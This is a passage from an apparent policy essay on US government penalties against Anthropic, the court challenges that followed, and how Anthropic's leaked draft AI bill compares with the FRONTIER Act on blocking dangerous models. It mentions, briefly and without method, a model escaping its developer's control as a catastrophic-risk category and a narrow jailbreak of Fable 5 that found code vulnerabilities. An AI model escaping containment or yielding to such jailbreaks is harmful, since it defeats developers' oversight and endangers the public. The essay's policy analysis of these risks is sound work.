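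Blocking power is more dangerous than an audit, however, because a company may not survive an order that takes its main product away. Even the narrower measures against Anthropic led more than a hundred business customers to ask the company about the risks of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would have reduced its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A group of 38 employees of large AI companies told Lin that such penalties discourage specialists from debating the dangers of AI in public. An official with blocking power might get the same silence without issuing an order, and a court would then have no order to strike down.

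#### Correction by the courts

The courts did restrain the government, quickly at first. Lin suspended the measures 27 days after the president announced them and 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final judgment took six months. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse interim relief. It later upheld the designation, which was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth signed it.

The speed of a court's ruling matters because frontier models lose their commercial value within months. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order to suspend a model would last up to 45 days. A judge as fast as Lin might lift a wrongful order with four weeks left, but a slower court might not rule until the order had expired. The bill sends challenges to the courts in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit hears appeals, so developers would probably face the same deference to the government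 that Anthropic did.

Courts are better at correcting bad faith than technical mistakes. Lin could see from dates and emails that officials had decided first and found reasons later. It would have been much harder for her to judge whether a model was likely to help someone build a weapon. A judge might well defer to an impartial official who had made an honest technical mistake.

Export controls are even harder to challenge. The main statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary court review that let Lin call the supply-chain designation arbitrary. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution, but it then has to prove something like retaliation, whereas carelessness could be enough under ordinary review.

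A company can also win in court without getting the government's decision reversed. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai Technology, a Chinese firm it had listed as a military company. The judges sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place.

#### Correction by elections

Voters can replace an administration but not a company's founders. However, elections are a slow remedy for a single firm that officials treat unfairly, and voters judge a president on many things besides how he treats AI developers. If officials delay one company's model and approve another's, most voters will never hear about it.

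A statute written for officials its sponsors trust will eventually be available to officials they distrust. Republicans who are comfortable with Hegseth's use of procurement law, or Democrats who would trust their own Commerce Secretary to license models, should ask how the other party would use the same authority. Because either party could lose power, both have a reason to want limits, provided they agree on them before either knows who will be in office.

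#### Whether the lack of a statute made things worse

Congress had not given the government a specific power to block AI models, but officials still intervened against Anthropic's. They used two procurement laws and the export rules, none of which Congress had written to deal with AI safety. No AI statute defined an unacceptable danger, set the evidence officials needed or specified how soon the company should have a hearing. LawAI wants legislation to fill this gap.

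The supply-chain cases are a reason not to expect too much from a statute. Hegseth ignored several of the safeguards written into section 3252. The safeguards were still useful, because they gave Lin specific requirements to compare with his conduct. She could point to the missing discussion of less intrusive measures and to the risk assessment from the wrong official. Small differences in wording may have mattered too. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", a word that hardly fits an American supplier openly arguing about its contract, while section 4713 applies to "any person". Legislators who want to restrain a hostile official should therefore define the danger narrowly and specify what must be in the record before an order takes effect. Anthropic's experience may be one reason the draft bill it circulated limited the government's blocking power.

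A new law would also have to close the older routes for restricting developers, or an administration could keep using whichever had the fewest safeguards. The July FRONTIER Act partly did this by making the Commerce Secretary the only federal official who could restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to punish a developer could still give another reason, such as espionage or, as the Pentagon did in March, a supplier's reliability.

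## The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic proposed its own limits on what officials could do to a developer. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed the draft. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, a June policy paper, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

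Many AI safety advocates were angry because they found Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the points they cared about most. In October, the FRONTIER Act was still the bipartisan bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days at first |
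| When the developer can contest the order | Before it takes effect | Mainly afterwards, in a hearing and then in court |
| Who may evaluate models | Organisations that register and certify themselves | Organisations with a Commerce Department licence |
| Who can update the standards | Congress | A new under secretary |
| Other federal officials | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk |
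| State laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Displaced | Displaced |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Displaced | No similar bar |
| Company security and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

### What would count as dangerous enough

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model's escape from its developer's control, or a cyberattack.

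FRONTIER uses the same two figures, so any objection that they are too high applies to both bills. But its list of causes is longer, and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by the model itself. For example, FRONTIER would cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, but nerve gas is not among the three causes in Anthropic's draft.

The word "imminent" could restrict the government more than the figures do. Officials could act before the damage occurred, but they would have to show that it was close. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 2% chance of contributing to an attack that killed 100,000 people within the next year. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, forty times the threshold, yet a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. FRONTIER uses the same word but defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally,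 that definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be a year away.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X within days. He said that the figures came directly from California law and would not absolve a company of liability, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply and responds to each point. Mowshowitz thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July has strengthened the case for lower thresholds, because people who want them can now point to a real incident.

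Cimino's defence also overlooks that the draft uses the figures to limit when the government may act, and not only, as in California, to define the dangers that a company must plan for and report. The government therefore could not use this law against a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people.

### From the evaluator to the judge

Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. FRONTIER also allows 72 hours, but counts them from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. An evaluator that identified a risk halfway through a long assessment could therefore report it later under the draft bill than under FRONTIER.

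Hashim explains that, to stop the model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, rather than rely on the evaluator's report alone. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Judges reviewing an agency's decision already interpret the law for themselves, but on technical facts they usually ask only whether the agency's conclusion was reasonable. The draft would end that deference. Suppose government scientists concluded that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the company's scientists disagreed, with respectable evidence on both sides. The government would probably win under ordinary review, but under the draft a judge with no training in biology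 would have to decide who was right. A judge who could not tell would probably rule for the developer, because the party seeking a court order normally has to prove its case.

Judges also commonly weigh the harm to both sides before they issue an injunction. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objected that the draft mentions only the harm from blocking a model. It does not tell the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, because the department must first prove the danger. But the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress had listed the considerations it wanted and left this one out.

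The harm to the developer also grows with its size. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $4.2 billion if its products were off the market for a month, while a company with $600 million would lose about $50 million. The judge would have more reason to hesitate over the larger company's model, even though that model probably has more users and could do more damage.

Cimino replied that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an evaluator's assessment. He wanted judges to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but added that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

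Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks officials should therefore take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He notes that even under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer first.

Whether officials should act before or after a court has ruled depends on how often they would be right and how much harm a delay could do. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. If a court took as long to decide whether to block a model, FRONTIER could keep a safe model off the market for 17 days, and Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous one running for 17 days. Let *p* be the chance that officials are right, *H* the harm a dangerous model would do during the wait, and *L* the loss from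 suspending a safe one. Acting first is better if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 17 days of lost sales come to about $2.3 billion. That probably overstates *L*, since many customers could switch to a competitor. Acting first is better when *H* exceeds $2.3 billion if officials are right half the time, or $21 billion if they are right one time in ten. A disaster just above the draft's $1 billion threshold would not justify acting first in either case, but one that cost $100 billion would in both. Anthropic's procedure is therefore easier to defend for the smallest disasters it covers than for the ones Mowshowitz has in mind.

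Anthropic (2026) had already described a compromise in its Advanced AI Framework. It listed several ways to restrain an agency, including making it sue for any remedy it wanted. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, the company added, the law could allow provisional measures that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

The draft does not require evaluators to be licensed and sets no standards for them. Developers could pay the evaluators who assess them, provided the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

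The condition on payment prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator would still want repeat business. If it earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, a harsh report could cost it $20 million, even though this year's fee is safe. The auditors in Gujarat who passed so many polluting factories had the same reason to please their clients.

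FRONTIER also lets developers pay the outside firms that audit their compliance each year, but the U.S. House bill text requires a licensed evaluator for the deeper assessments of the largest developers. An evaluator that had verified inadequately protected models would lose its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator could therefore lose all its business by being lenient instead of reporting problems honestly.

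Policy Gradients, which supports FRONTIER, argues that this arrangement uses the industry's specialists while leaving the government to set the criteria. But the arrangement depends on a capable licensing office, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does too little to set one up.

Anthropic had anticipated Bullock's objection. In its June framework, it warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also recommended publishing standards, using public or pooled funding, and exploring a licensing system.

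Cimino said Anthropic would make it clearer that states should have an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Illinois, for example, could then refuse to accept careless evaluators. But the draft preempted state laws on third-party evaluation, so Anthropic would have to change that clause first. Developers could also face different standards in different states, which a single federal law is supposed to prevent.

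### Other officials and the states

According to Bot Mutiny, the draft would bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The June export-control directive gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want this. FRONTIER's version of this ban is narrower and covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

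Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. If so, officials could repeat what they did in June, and the clause would protect developers much less than its wording suggests. If courts read the clause broadly, it would protect developers well, but it could also stop officials from acting when they had good reason to, such as evidence that foreign spies had tampered with a model.

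Like FRONTIER, the draft would displace the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State laws on child safety and civil rights would survive, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would probably displace the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic had praised, because they are a form of third-party evaluation. A company can reasonably prefer one good federal law to several good state laws, but evaluators who certify themselves are a poor substitute for the reviews Massachusetts was offering.

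Unlike FRONTIER, Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier models. Today, for example, a state attorney general could ask a state judge to stop a dangerous model as a public nuisance. Nobody knows whether such a case would succeed, but the draft would rule it out.

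Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "scalpel-like". He pointed out that the draft let states protect children and whistleblowers and kept the common law on liability, under which injured people can sue. He said the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. He conceded that the language was "not precise enough" and promised a revision that would clarify the states' role, including in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

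Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the original wording, but said the draft was not a very strong federal standard. He is right by Anthropic's own test. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed preemption unless federal law at least matched the strongest measures the framework proposed for catastrophic risks, and the draft left out several of them. The common law is also a limited replacement for the state powers the draft would remove, because most liability suits come after the harm.

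### Rules that only Congress could strengthen

The draft bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would displace the state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter, and it has not yet passed any law of this kind. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help next year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

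FRONTIER would give the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and require a yearly review of those rules. A hostile official could use that authority to harass a company, so a fixed law offers developers some protection. Anthropic's framework instead recommended that an agency review at least yearly which developers the law covers, and that any broader power to write rules come with procedural and judicial safeguards against such abuse.

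Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to turn into policy language. This explains why the draft contained no speed limit on AI development. It explains less well why the draft lacked licensing and updated standards, since American agencies have long used both in other industries.

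Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on FRONTIER. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it addresses both the risks of AI systems doing AI research and containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment its developer meant to keep it in. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk depends on a single incident. A model that helps to build a far more dangerous successor may never cause such an incident itself, so a law that directly addresses automated research could reach the danger earlier. But automated research is not one of the three causes for which the draft would let a judge block a model.

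### Amodei's account

In December Amodei described the draft much less favourably than his company's spokesperson had in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He said his team then went beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document, and made the preemption clause too broad. He added that he had not read the text, that it fell short of a formal bill, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

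If he had not read the draft, it is poor evidence of his motives but still good evidence of what his company put before Congress. It also shows that his essays are not a reliable guide to the legal text his staff may offer. His admission concerns preemption, not the procedure for blocking a model, and in his December post he defended making officials go through the courts.

Mowshowitz accepts that no circulated bill is perfect, but thinks a company's draft shows what it is asking for and roughly what compromises it would accept. This mattered more because Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own AI safety bill in October, while Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Anyone who preferred a smaller role could now say that even Anthropic had not asked for more. Politico did not identify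 the lawmakers who received the draft, and its reporting does not show that the text influenced the Senate talks.

### Whom each clause protects

To prove regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic must first state what the public interest requires. That is easier than usual here because Anthropic had published its own account of good regulation, the June framework, four months before the leak. Critics can then judge each clause of the draft bill by whether it makes oversight less demanding for developers and whether it helps prevent abuse by officials.

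| Clause | What developers gain | Protection against a hostile official |
|---|---|---|
| The government must go to court first | Their models stay available while the case continues | Strong |
| The judge gives no deference | Their experts start level with the government's | Strong |
| The judge considers the harm from blocking a model | An argument against any order, strongest for the largest companies | Some, but weighing both kinds of harm would also protect them |
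| No other federal official may suspend a model | Only one federal office can seek to suspend their models | Strong if courts read it broadly |
| Evaluators certify themselves | Cheaper and gentler assessments | Almost none |
| The department cannot set standards | No stricter rules without a new law | Some, but court review of new rules would also help |
| State safety laws give way | Fewer duties, and no state orders over catastrophic risk | None against federal officials |

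The first two clauses in the table make it harder for an official to punish a developer, but also harder to stop a model that really is dangerous. The bar on other officials mainly prevents abuse, if Cimino is right that it does not affect the government's national security powers.

The clause that lets evaluators certify themselves is the clearest case of one that favours developers. Officials could abuse a licensing system by approving only evaluators they liked, but standards and court review would limit that danger. The lack of licensing also hurts developers, because a company facing a false accusation would want an evaluator whose independence a judge could trust, and a judge would have little reason to trust a self-certified firm that the company chose and paid.

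The draft's main departures from the June framework make oversight lighter. They could reflect a deliberate attempt to weaken the law, or lawyers used to protecting their client may have written them without anyone senior checking their work. Anthropic's part in the lobbying is beyond dispute, but its intent is unclear. Because the draft did not become law, it did not move policy away from the public interest and was at most an attempt at regulatory capture.

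The draft is also poor evidence for Sacks's accusation that Anthropic seeks strict rules that only it can easily meet. Most of these clauses would help OpenAI and Google too, and none clearly burdens a start-up more than it burdens Anthropic. If the draft was an attempt at capture, it was corrosive capture, which weakens regulation.

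## How distrust of the company and distrust of the state affect each other

Anthropic's draft bill proposed requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before it could block a model. This would prevent a Secretary with a grudge from taking Claude off the market by signing a letter, but it would also force a Secretary who had just learned that Claude could help someone make a virus to go to court first.

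According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter that forced two Claude models offline in June. Most of the bills in Congress and Anthropic's own draft would rely on the same department to stop dangerous models. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and wants a stronger regulator would therefore be strengthening an agency that Anthropic has reason to distrust.

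The penalties also make Anthropic's motives harder to judge. A company that officials have punished has an honest reason to ask for limits on their discretion, and a company that simply wants light regulation can give the same reason. Suppose that before the penalties, a public-spirited company had a 20% chance of asking Congress to make officials go to court first, and a self-interested company had a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company was public-spirited would lower that to 22% after hearing the request. If the penalties raised the chances of asking to 60% and 80%, the observer would lower it only to 43%. These numbers are invented, but any penalty that gives both kinds of company a reason to make the request will make the request weaker evidence of their motives.

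### What Anthropic fears more

After the draft leaked, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Hashim, who quotes the remark, also thinks the draft clearly came from a company protecting itself after a "capricious" executive had targeted it. They are claiming both that fear of officials shaped the draft and that Anthropic cared less about whether the law would work.

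The dates partly support the first claim. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework two days before the June directive, and the framework already listed ways to restrain an agency. One was to make the agency sue. Another, "cabined discretion", would let it act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. A third would make it apply the same standards to equally capable models. The June directive can't have prompted these ideas, but the Pentagon's measures in February and March could have. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, Amodei asked for a power to block models that included protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

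But fear of officials explains only part of the draft. Officials had used procurement law and export controls against Anthropic, so a company concerned mainly with protecting itself would have tried to restrict those powers. By Cimino's account, the draft did not. Anthropic may have thought Congress would never restrict them, but that would not explain why the draft also let evaluators certify themselves.

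Amodei's comparison with aviation also counts against the draft. In his June essay, he proposed regulating AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with officials blocking or reversing a release that failed to meet high safety standards. The FAA can ground a plane without first winning a lawsuit. Amodei could answer that aviation officials have not used groundings to punish critics, but he didn't limit the comparison on those grounds in his essay.

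The evidence for the second claim is weaker outside the draft. On June 12, hours after receiving the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Harvey (2026), in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, wrote that the company "kinda asked for this", though he thought its complaint about the procedure was good. Anthropic could have used the directive as a reason to stop supporting that power, but it had published its framework only two days earlier, and a sudden reversal would have been embarrassing.

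Amodei's November essay fits the accusation less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. This partly answers Erickson's complaint that Amodei's September essay left out liability.

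State officials and injured people, as well as the Commerce Department, could then enforce rules against Anthropic. A company that feared enforcement in general would not ask for more enforcers, but one that feared a single powerful office might, because many states and courts are unlikely to share the same grudge. Amodei wrote the essay after the draft had embarrassed Anthropic, so he may have been repairing the damage. But the June framework had already said that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity, and that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

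Mowshowitz's sentence therefore describes the draft better than it describes Anthropic's other positions. The company publicly said it wanted a strong law with protection against abuse, then gave congressional offices a draft that included some of that protection but was much weaker than the law it had described.

Mowshowitz takes the potential for abuse by officials seriously, especially the use of threats. But he points out that the government already blocks models before arguing about them, in what he calls "a terrible ad hoc fashion". He would prefer a formal procedure that allows a quick challenge in court. He and Anthropic disagree largely about how many mistaken blocks the public should accept to stop one dangerous model.

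### The price of blocking first

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers release 100 frontier models, 2 of them dangerous. An agency that can block models before going to court stops 90% of the dangerous ones. It also wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones if it is fair, and 20% if it is vindictive. If a court must decide first, the government stops 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones.

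| Who decides first | Dangerous models stopped, of 2 | Safe models blocked, of 98 | Extra safe models blocked for each extra dangerous one stopped, compared with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court | 0.8 | 0.98 | – |
| A fair agency | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.92 |
| A vindictive agency | 1.8 | 19.6 | 18.62 |
| A vindictive agency that also favours some companies | 0.9 | 19.6 | About 186 |

The fair agency stops one more dangerous model than the court does (1.8 − 0.8) and wrongly blocks 3.92 more safe ones (4.9 − 0.98). The vindictive agency stops as many dangerous models as the fair one, but wrongly blocks 18.62 more safe models than the court does.

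In the last row, officials are lenient with companies they like, which halves the agency's detection rate to 45%. The agency still blocks 18.62 more safe models than the court, but it now stops only 0.1 more dangerous ones. That is about 186 extra safe models blocked for each extra dangerous model stopped, ten times as many as before. If favouritism pushed detection below 40%, the court would stop more dangerous models than the agency and also block fewer safe ones.

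To compare these figures with the harm from a dangerous model, suppose a wrongful block costs $2.3 billion, about 17 days of sales for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue. Under the fair agency, blocking first is then worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than about $9 billion of harm. The threshold rises to about $43 billion under the vindictive agency, and to about $428 billion if that agency also has favourites.

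Congress does not know which agency it will get, since the officials will change. If a fair agency and the worst one are equally likely, blocking first stops an average of 0.55 more dangerous models and wrongly blocks 11.27 more safe ones. That is about 20 safe models wrongly blocked for each additional dangerous one stopped, so blocking first is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model exceeds roughly $47 billion.

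This supports Mowshowitz's argument when the possible disaster is very large. Even 186 wrongful blocks would do little harm compared with a permanent loss of control over the future. But his argument holds only if the agency catches more dangerous models than the court would. Even someone who cares about safety and not about Anthropic's revenue should worry about favouritism, because officials who excuse their friends can leave the public less safe than a slow court would.

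The answer depends heavily on the court's detection rate, which nobody knows. If the court stopped 80% of dangerous models, the fair agency's price would rise from 3.92 to 19.6. The court's and the agency's detection rates would both depend on what officials could learn about a model. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company. A careless evaluator would leave both the agency and the court with less information to act on.

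The table also doesn't show which developers suffer from the mistakes. Suppose one developer makes a fifth of the releases, and the vindictive agency treats everyone else fairly, wrongly blocking 5% of their safe models. To reach 20% overall, it would have to block 80% of the disfavoured developer's safe models, which could ruin that company even though the industry-wide rate looks tolerable.

The figures also treat a block that lasts two days the same as one that lasts a year, and they leave out the harm from threats that never lead to an order. They are based on the assumption that making officials go to court restrains a vindictive agency. If Congress required officials to go to court only under the new AI law, they could use export controls instead, and a developer might face the situation in the third or fourth row of the table whichever procedure Congress chose.

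### What the penalties do not prove

A company can be in conflict with one part of the government while seeking favourable rules from another. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The penalties show that the Pentagon was not doing Anthropic's bidding, but they do not rule out an attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulator. The Pentagon would not run the new safety regime, and Anthropic was showing its draft to congressional offices.

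Two days before the June directive, Axios predicted that Anthropic's new proposals would renew accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The directive did not make those accusations less plausible, because a rule that burdens start-ups still does so when officials dislike the company that proposed it. Penalties can even increase the incentive to capture regulation, since a company that officials have used their discretion to punish gains more from a law that removes that discretion.

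During the military dispute, Hegseth told Amodei what would happen if he refused, and Amodei refused anyway, at the risk of a large loss. This is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence of which safety regulator the company would want for itself.

Anthropic's defenders might also dismiss the capture charge because officials have used it against the company. David Sacks was a White House adviser when he made his accusation in October 2025, and the administration he served punished Anthropic a few months later. But in June 2025, *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, had already made the charge, arguing that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. The article criticised his essay against a ten-year moratorium on state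 AI laws.

The following March, Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* sided with Anthropic against the government, welcoming Lin's preliminary injunction and describing the Pentagon's designation as punishment. These positions are consistent, because someone who distrusts state power can object both when a company asks the state to restrain its competitors and when the state acts against that company.

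The magazine's argument in 2025 was not especially strong. It relied on a general suspicion of established firms that ask for regulation, but the moratorium Amodei opposed would have freed his own company from state rules. The evidence would be just as weak if no official had ever repeated the charge. Sacks's hostility is a reason to give his opinion little weight, but it can't settle whether a particular clause burdens competitors without protecting anyone.

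Some people might conclude that, because officials have abused their power, a responsible company should write the rules. Anthropic does not claim this, and has asked for government authority over its models. But the idea has some appeal because Anthropic knows better than most legislators what a badly designed procedure is like. It received the June directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern.

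A company that the government has mistreated has a claim to a remedy, and perhaps to a careful hearing when Congress drafts the next law. The mistreatment does not give it authority over its competitors or make it accountable to the public. Similarly, the people President Nixon's aides wanted audited deserved protection from politically motivated audits, but this did not entitle them to write the tax code.

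Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, considers the most generous reading of Anthropic's draft bill, which is that people who sincerely fear their own technology wanted to help the government intervene. He calls the bill "a bad joke" and also rejects the other AI companies' proposals for the future. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks this is a reason to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

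Neither argument depends on trusting the administration. Courts, state governments and legislators from both parties can limit what officials do without a developer's permission. But Merchant's blanket refusal risks rejecting good ideas. The framework's rule that an agency must treat equally capable models alike would protect Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic, and the agency could still block a dangerous model. Legislators can adopt such a clause on its merits without letting the company decide what else goes into the law.

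### Which competitors gained

Capture usually works through rules that favour an industry or some of its firms. Officials can produce a similar result by punishing one company and leaving its competitors alone. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if industry set out to bring it about. If officials acted on their own grievance, the competitors benefited by luck. Customers lose a supplier in either case.

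OpenAI was the most obvious beneficiary in February, when it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic. Talks had probably begun earlier, given how quickly the agreement came. The Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses, so OpenAI had reason to negotiate regardless of what happened to Anthropic. The timing shows that OpenAI gained from the dispute, but not that it asked for the penalties.

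Competitors stood to gain more as the government went beyond its contract dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, other companies could have competed for its military work. President Trump's order let them compete for work in the rest of the federal government too. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic could also have given them some of Anthropic's private business, but Lin stopped the ban.

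The public evidence does not show that a competitor supplied the grounds for those measures. The Pentagon's own negotiator wrote the justification, and no competitor filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Competitors could still have encouraged officials in private, but anyone making that accusation would need evidence.

On the source of the June directive, Harvey cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had told US officials about the problem with Fable 5. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and would lose money if the company suffered, so sabotage seems unlikely. Its researchers may simply have reported a flaw, as a regulator would want them to.

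Fairness depends on what officials did with the report. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that competing models could find them too, officials could have discovered this by trying the same request on those models.

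Fortune (2026) reported that industry insiders and policy experts reacted to the directive with disbelief, and some saw it as further targeting of Anthropic. Their suspicion is understandable after the events of February, but an honest mistake would have looked the same to outsiders.

Competitors probably gained less from the directive than they might have hoped. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its customers could return to an older version of Claude instead of switching to a competitor. The directive also gave buyers a reason to worry about American AI in general. Harvey wrote that companies now had to consider the geopolitics of where a model comes from, since the model might become unavailable overnight. Mowshowitz thinks the episode permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology, which would hurt OpenAI and Google too.

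Still, a company could exploit this route deliberately without lying. Reporting a flaw in a competitor's model takes little effort, and the reward could be large if officials suspend that model without testing similar ones. Anthropic itself has written to the US government to accuse the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting information from Claude to build its own AI tools. Some AI researchers called this regulatory capture by another means, because they suspected that Anthropic wanted a ban on Chinese open-weight models so that American businesses would buy Claude instead. The accusation could be accurate and still profit Anthropic, and an accurate report about Fable could likewise profit one of Anthropic's competitors.

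### Whether companies became more cautious

Punishing one company can also discourage others from criticising the government. Suppose a developer would lose $2.3 billion from a wrongful suspension, and its executives believe that public criticism would raise the chance of one by five percentage points. The expected cost of speaking is then $115 million, which few companies would accept.

Despite the penalties, employees of frontier developers spoke out about the dangers of AI in July, and several chief executives did so in September. But they were asking for the government's help, not criticising its conduct, so their statements are poor evidence that companies felt free to oppose it.

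The 38 employees of large AI companies who supported Anthropic in the case before Lin are a better test, because they criticised the penalties. This shows that the silence they warned of was not complete. But they spoke as individuals and had no federal contracts of their own to lose.

A company's silence is harder to interpret. OpenAI had a new agreement with the Pentagon, and by October several developers wanted an antitrust exemption that would require the government's support. These companies had commercial reasons not to criticise officials, whether or not the case against Anthropic frightened them. Internal messages about a statement that a company decided not to publish would be stronger evidence of fear, as would a clear change after February in what the company said about military uses of its models.

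Anthropic kept suing the government and objecting to its procedures, but often in mild language. Its June statement called the directive a "misunderstanding". In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that a White House accord had advocated measures like his own plan for embedded evaluators. He may agree with those policies, but Anthropic had good reason to be polite whatever he thought, because it had a case pending against the government and had just sold shares to the public.

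## Arrangements that rely on neither the company nor the president

Congress writes a law without knowing whether the officials who apply it will be lenient with a developer or vindictive towards it, and a rule that guards against one failure can make the other worse. Several designs try to avoid this trade-off by giving a decision, a payment or a piece of information to someone neither the company nor the president controls.

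### An independent commission

To keep a regulator at a distance from the president, Congress traditionally created a commission whose members served fixed terms, and let the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

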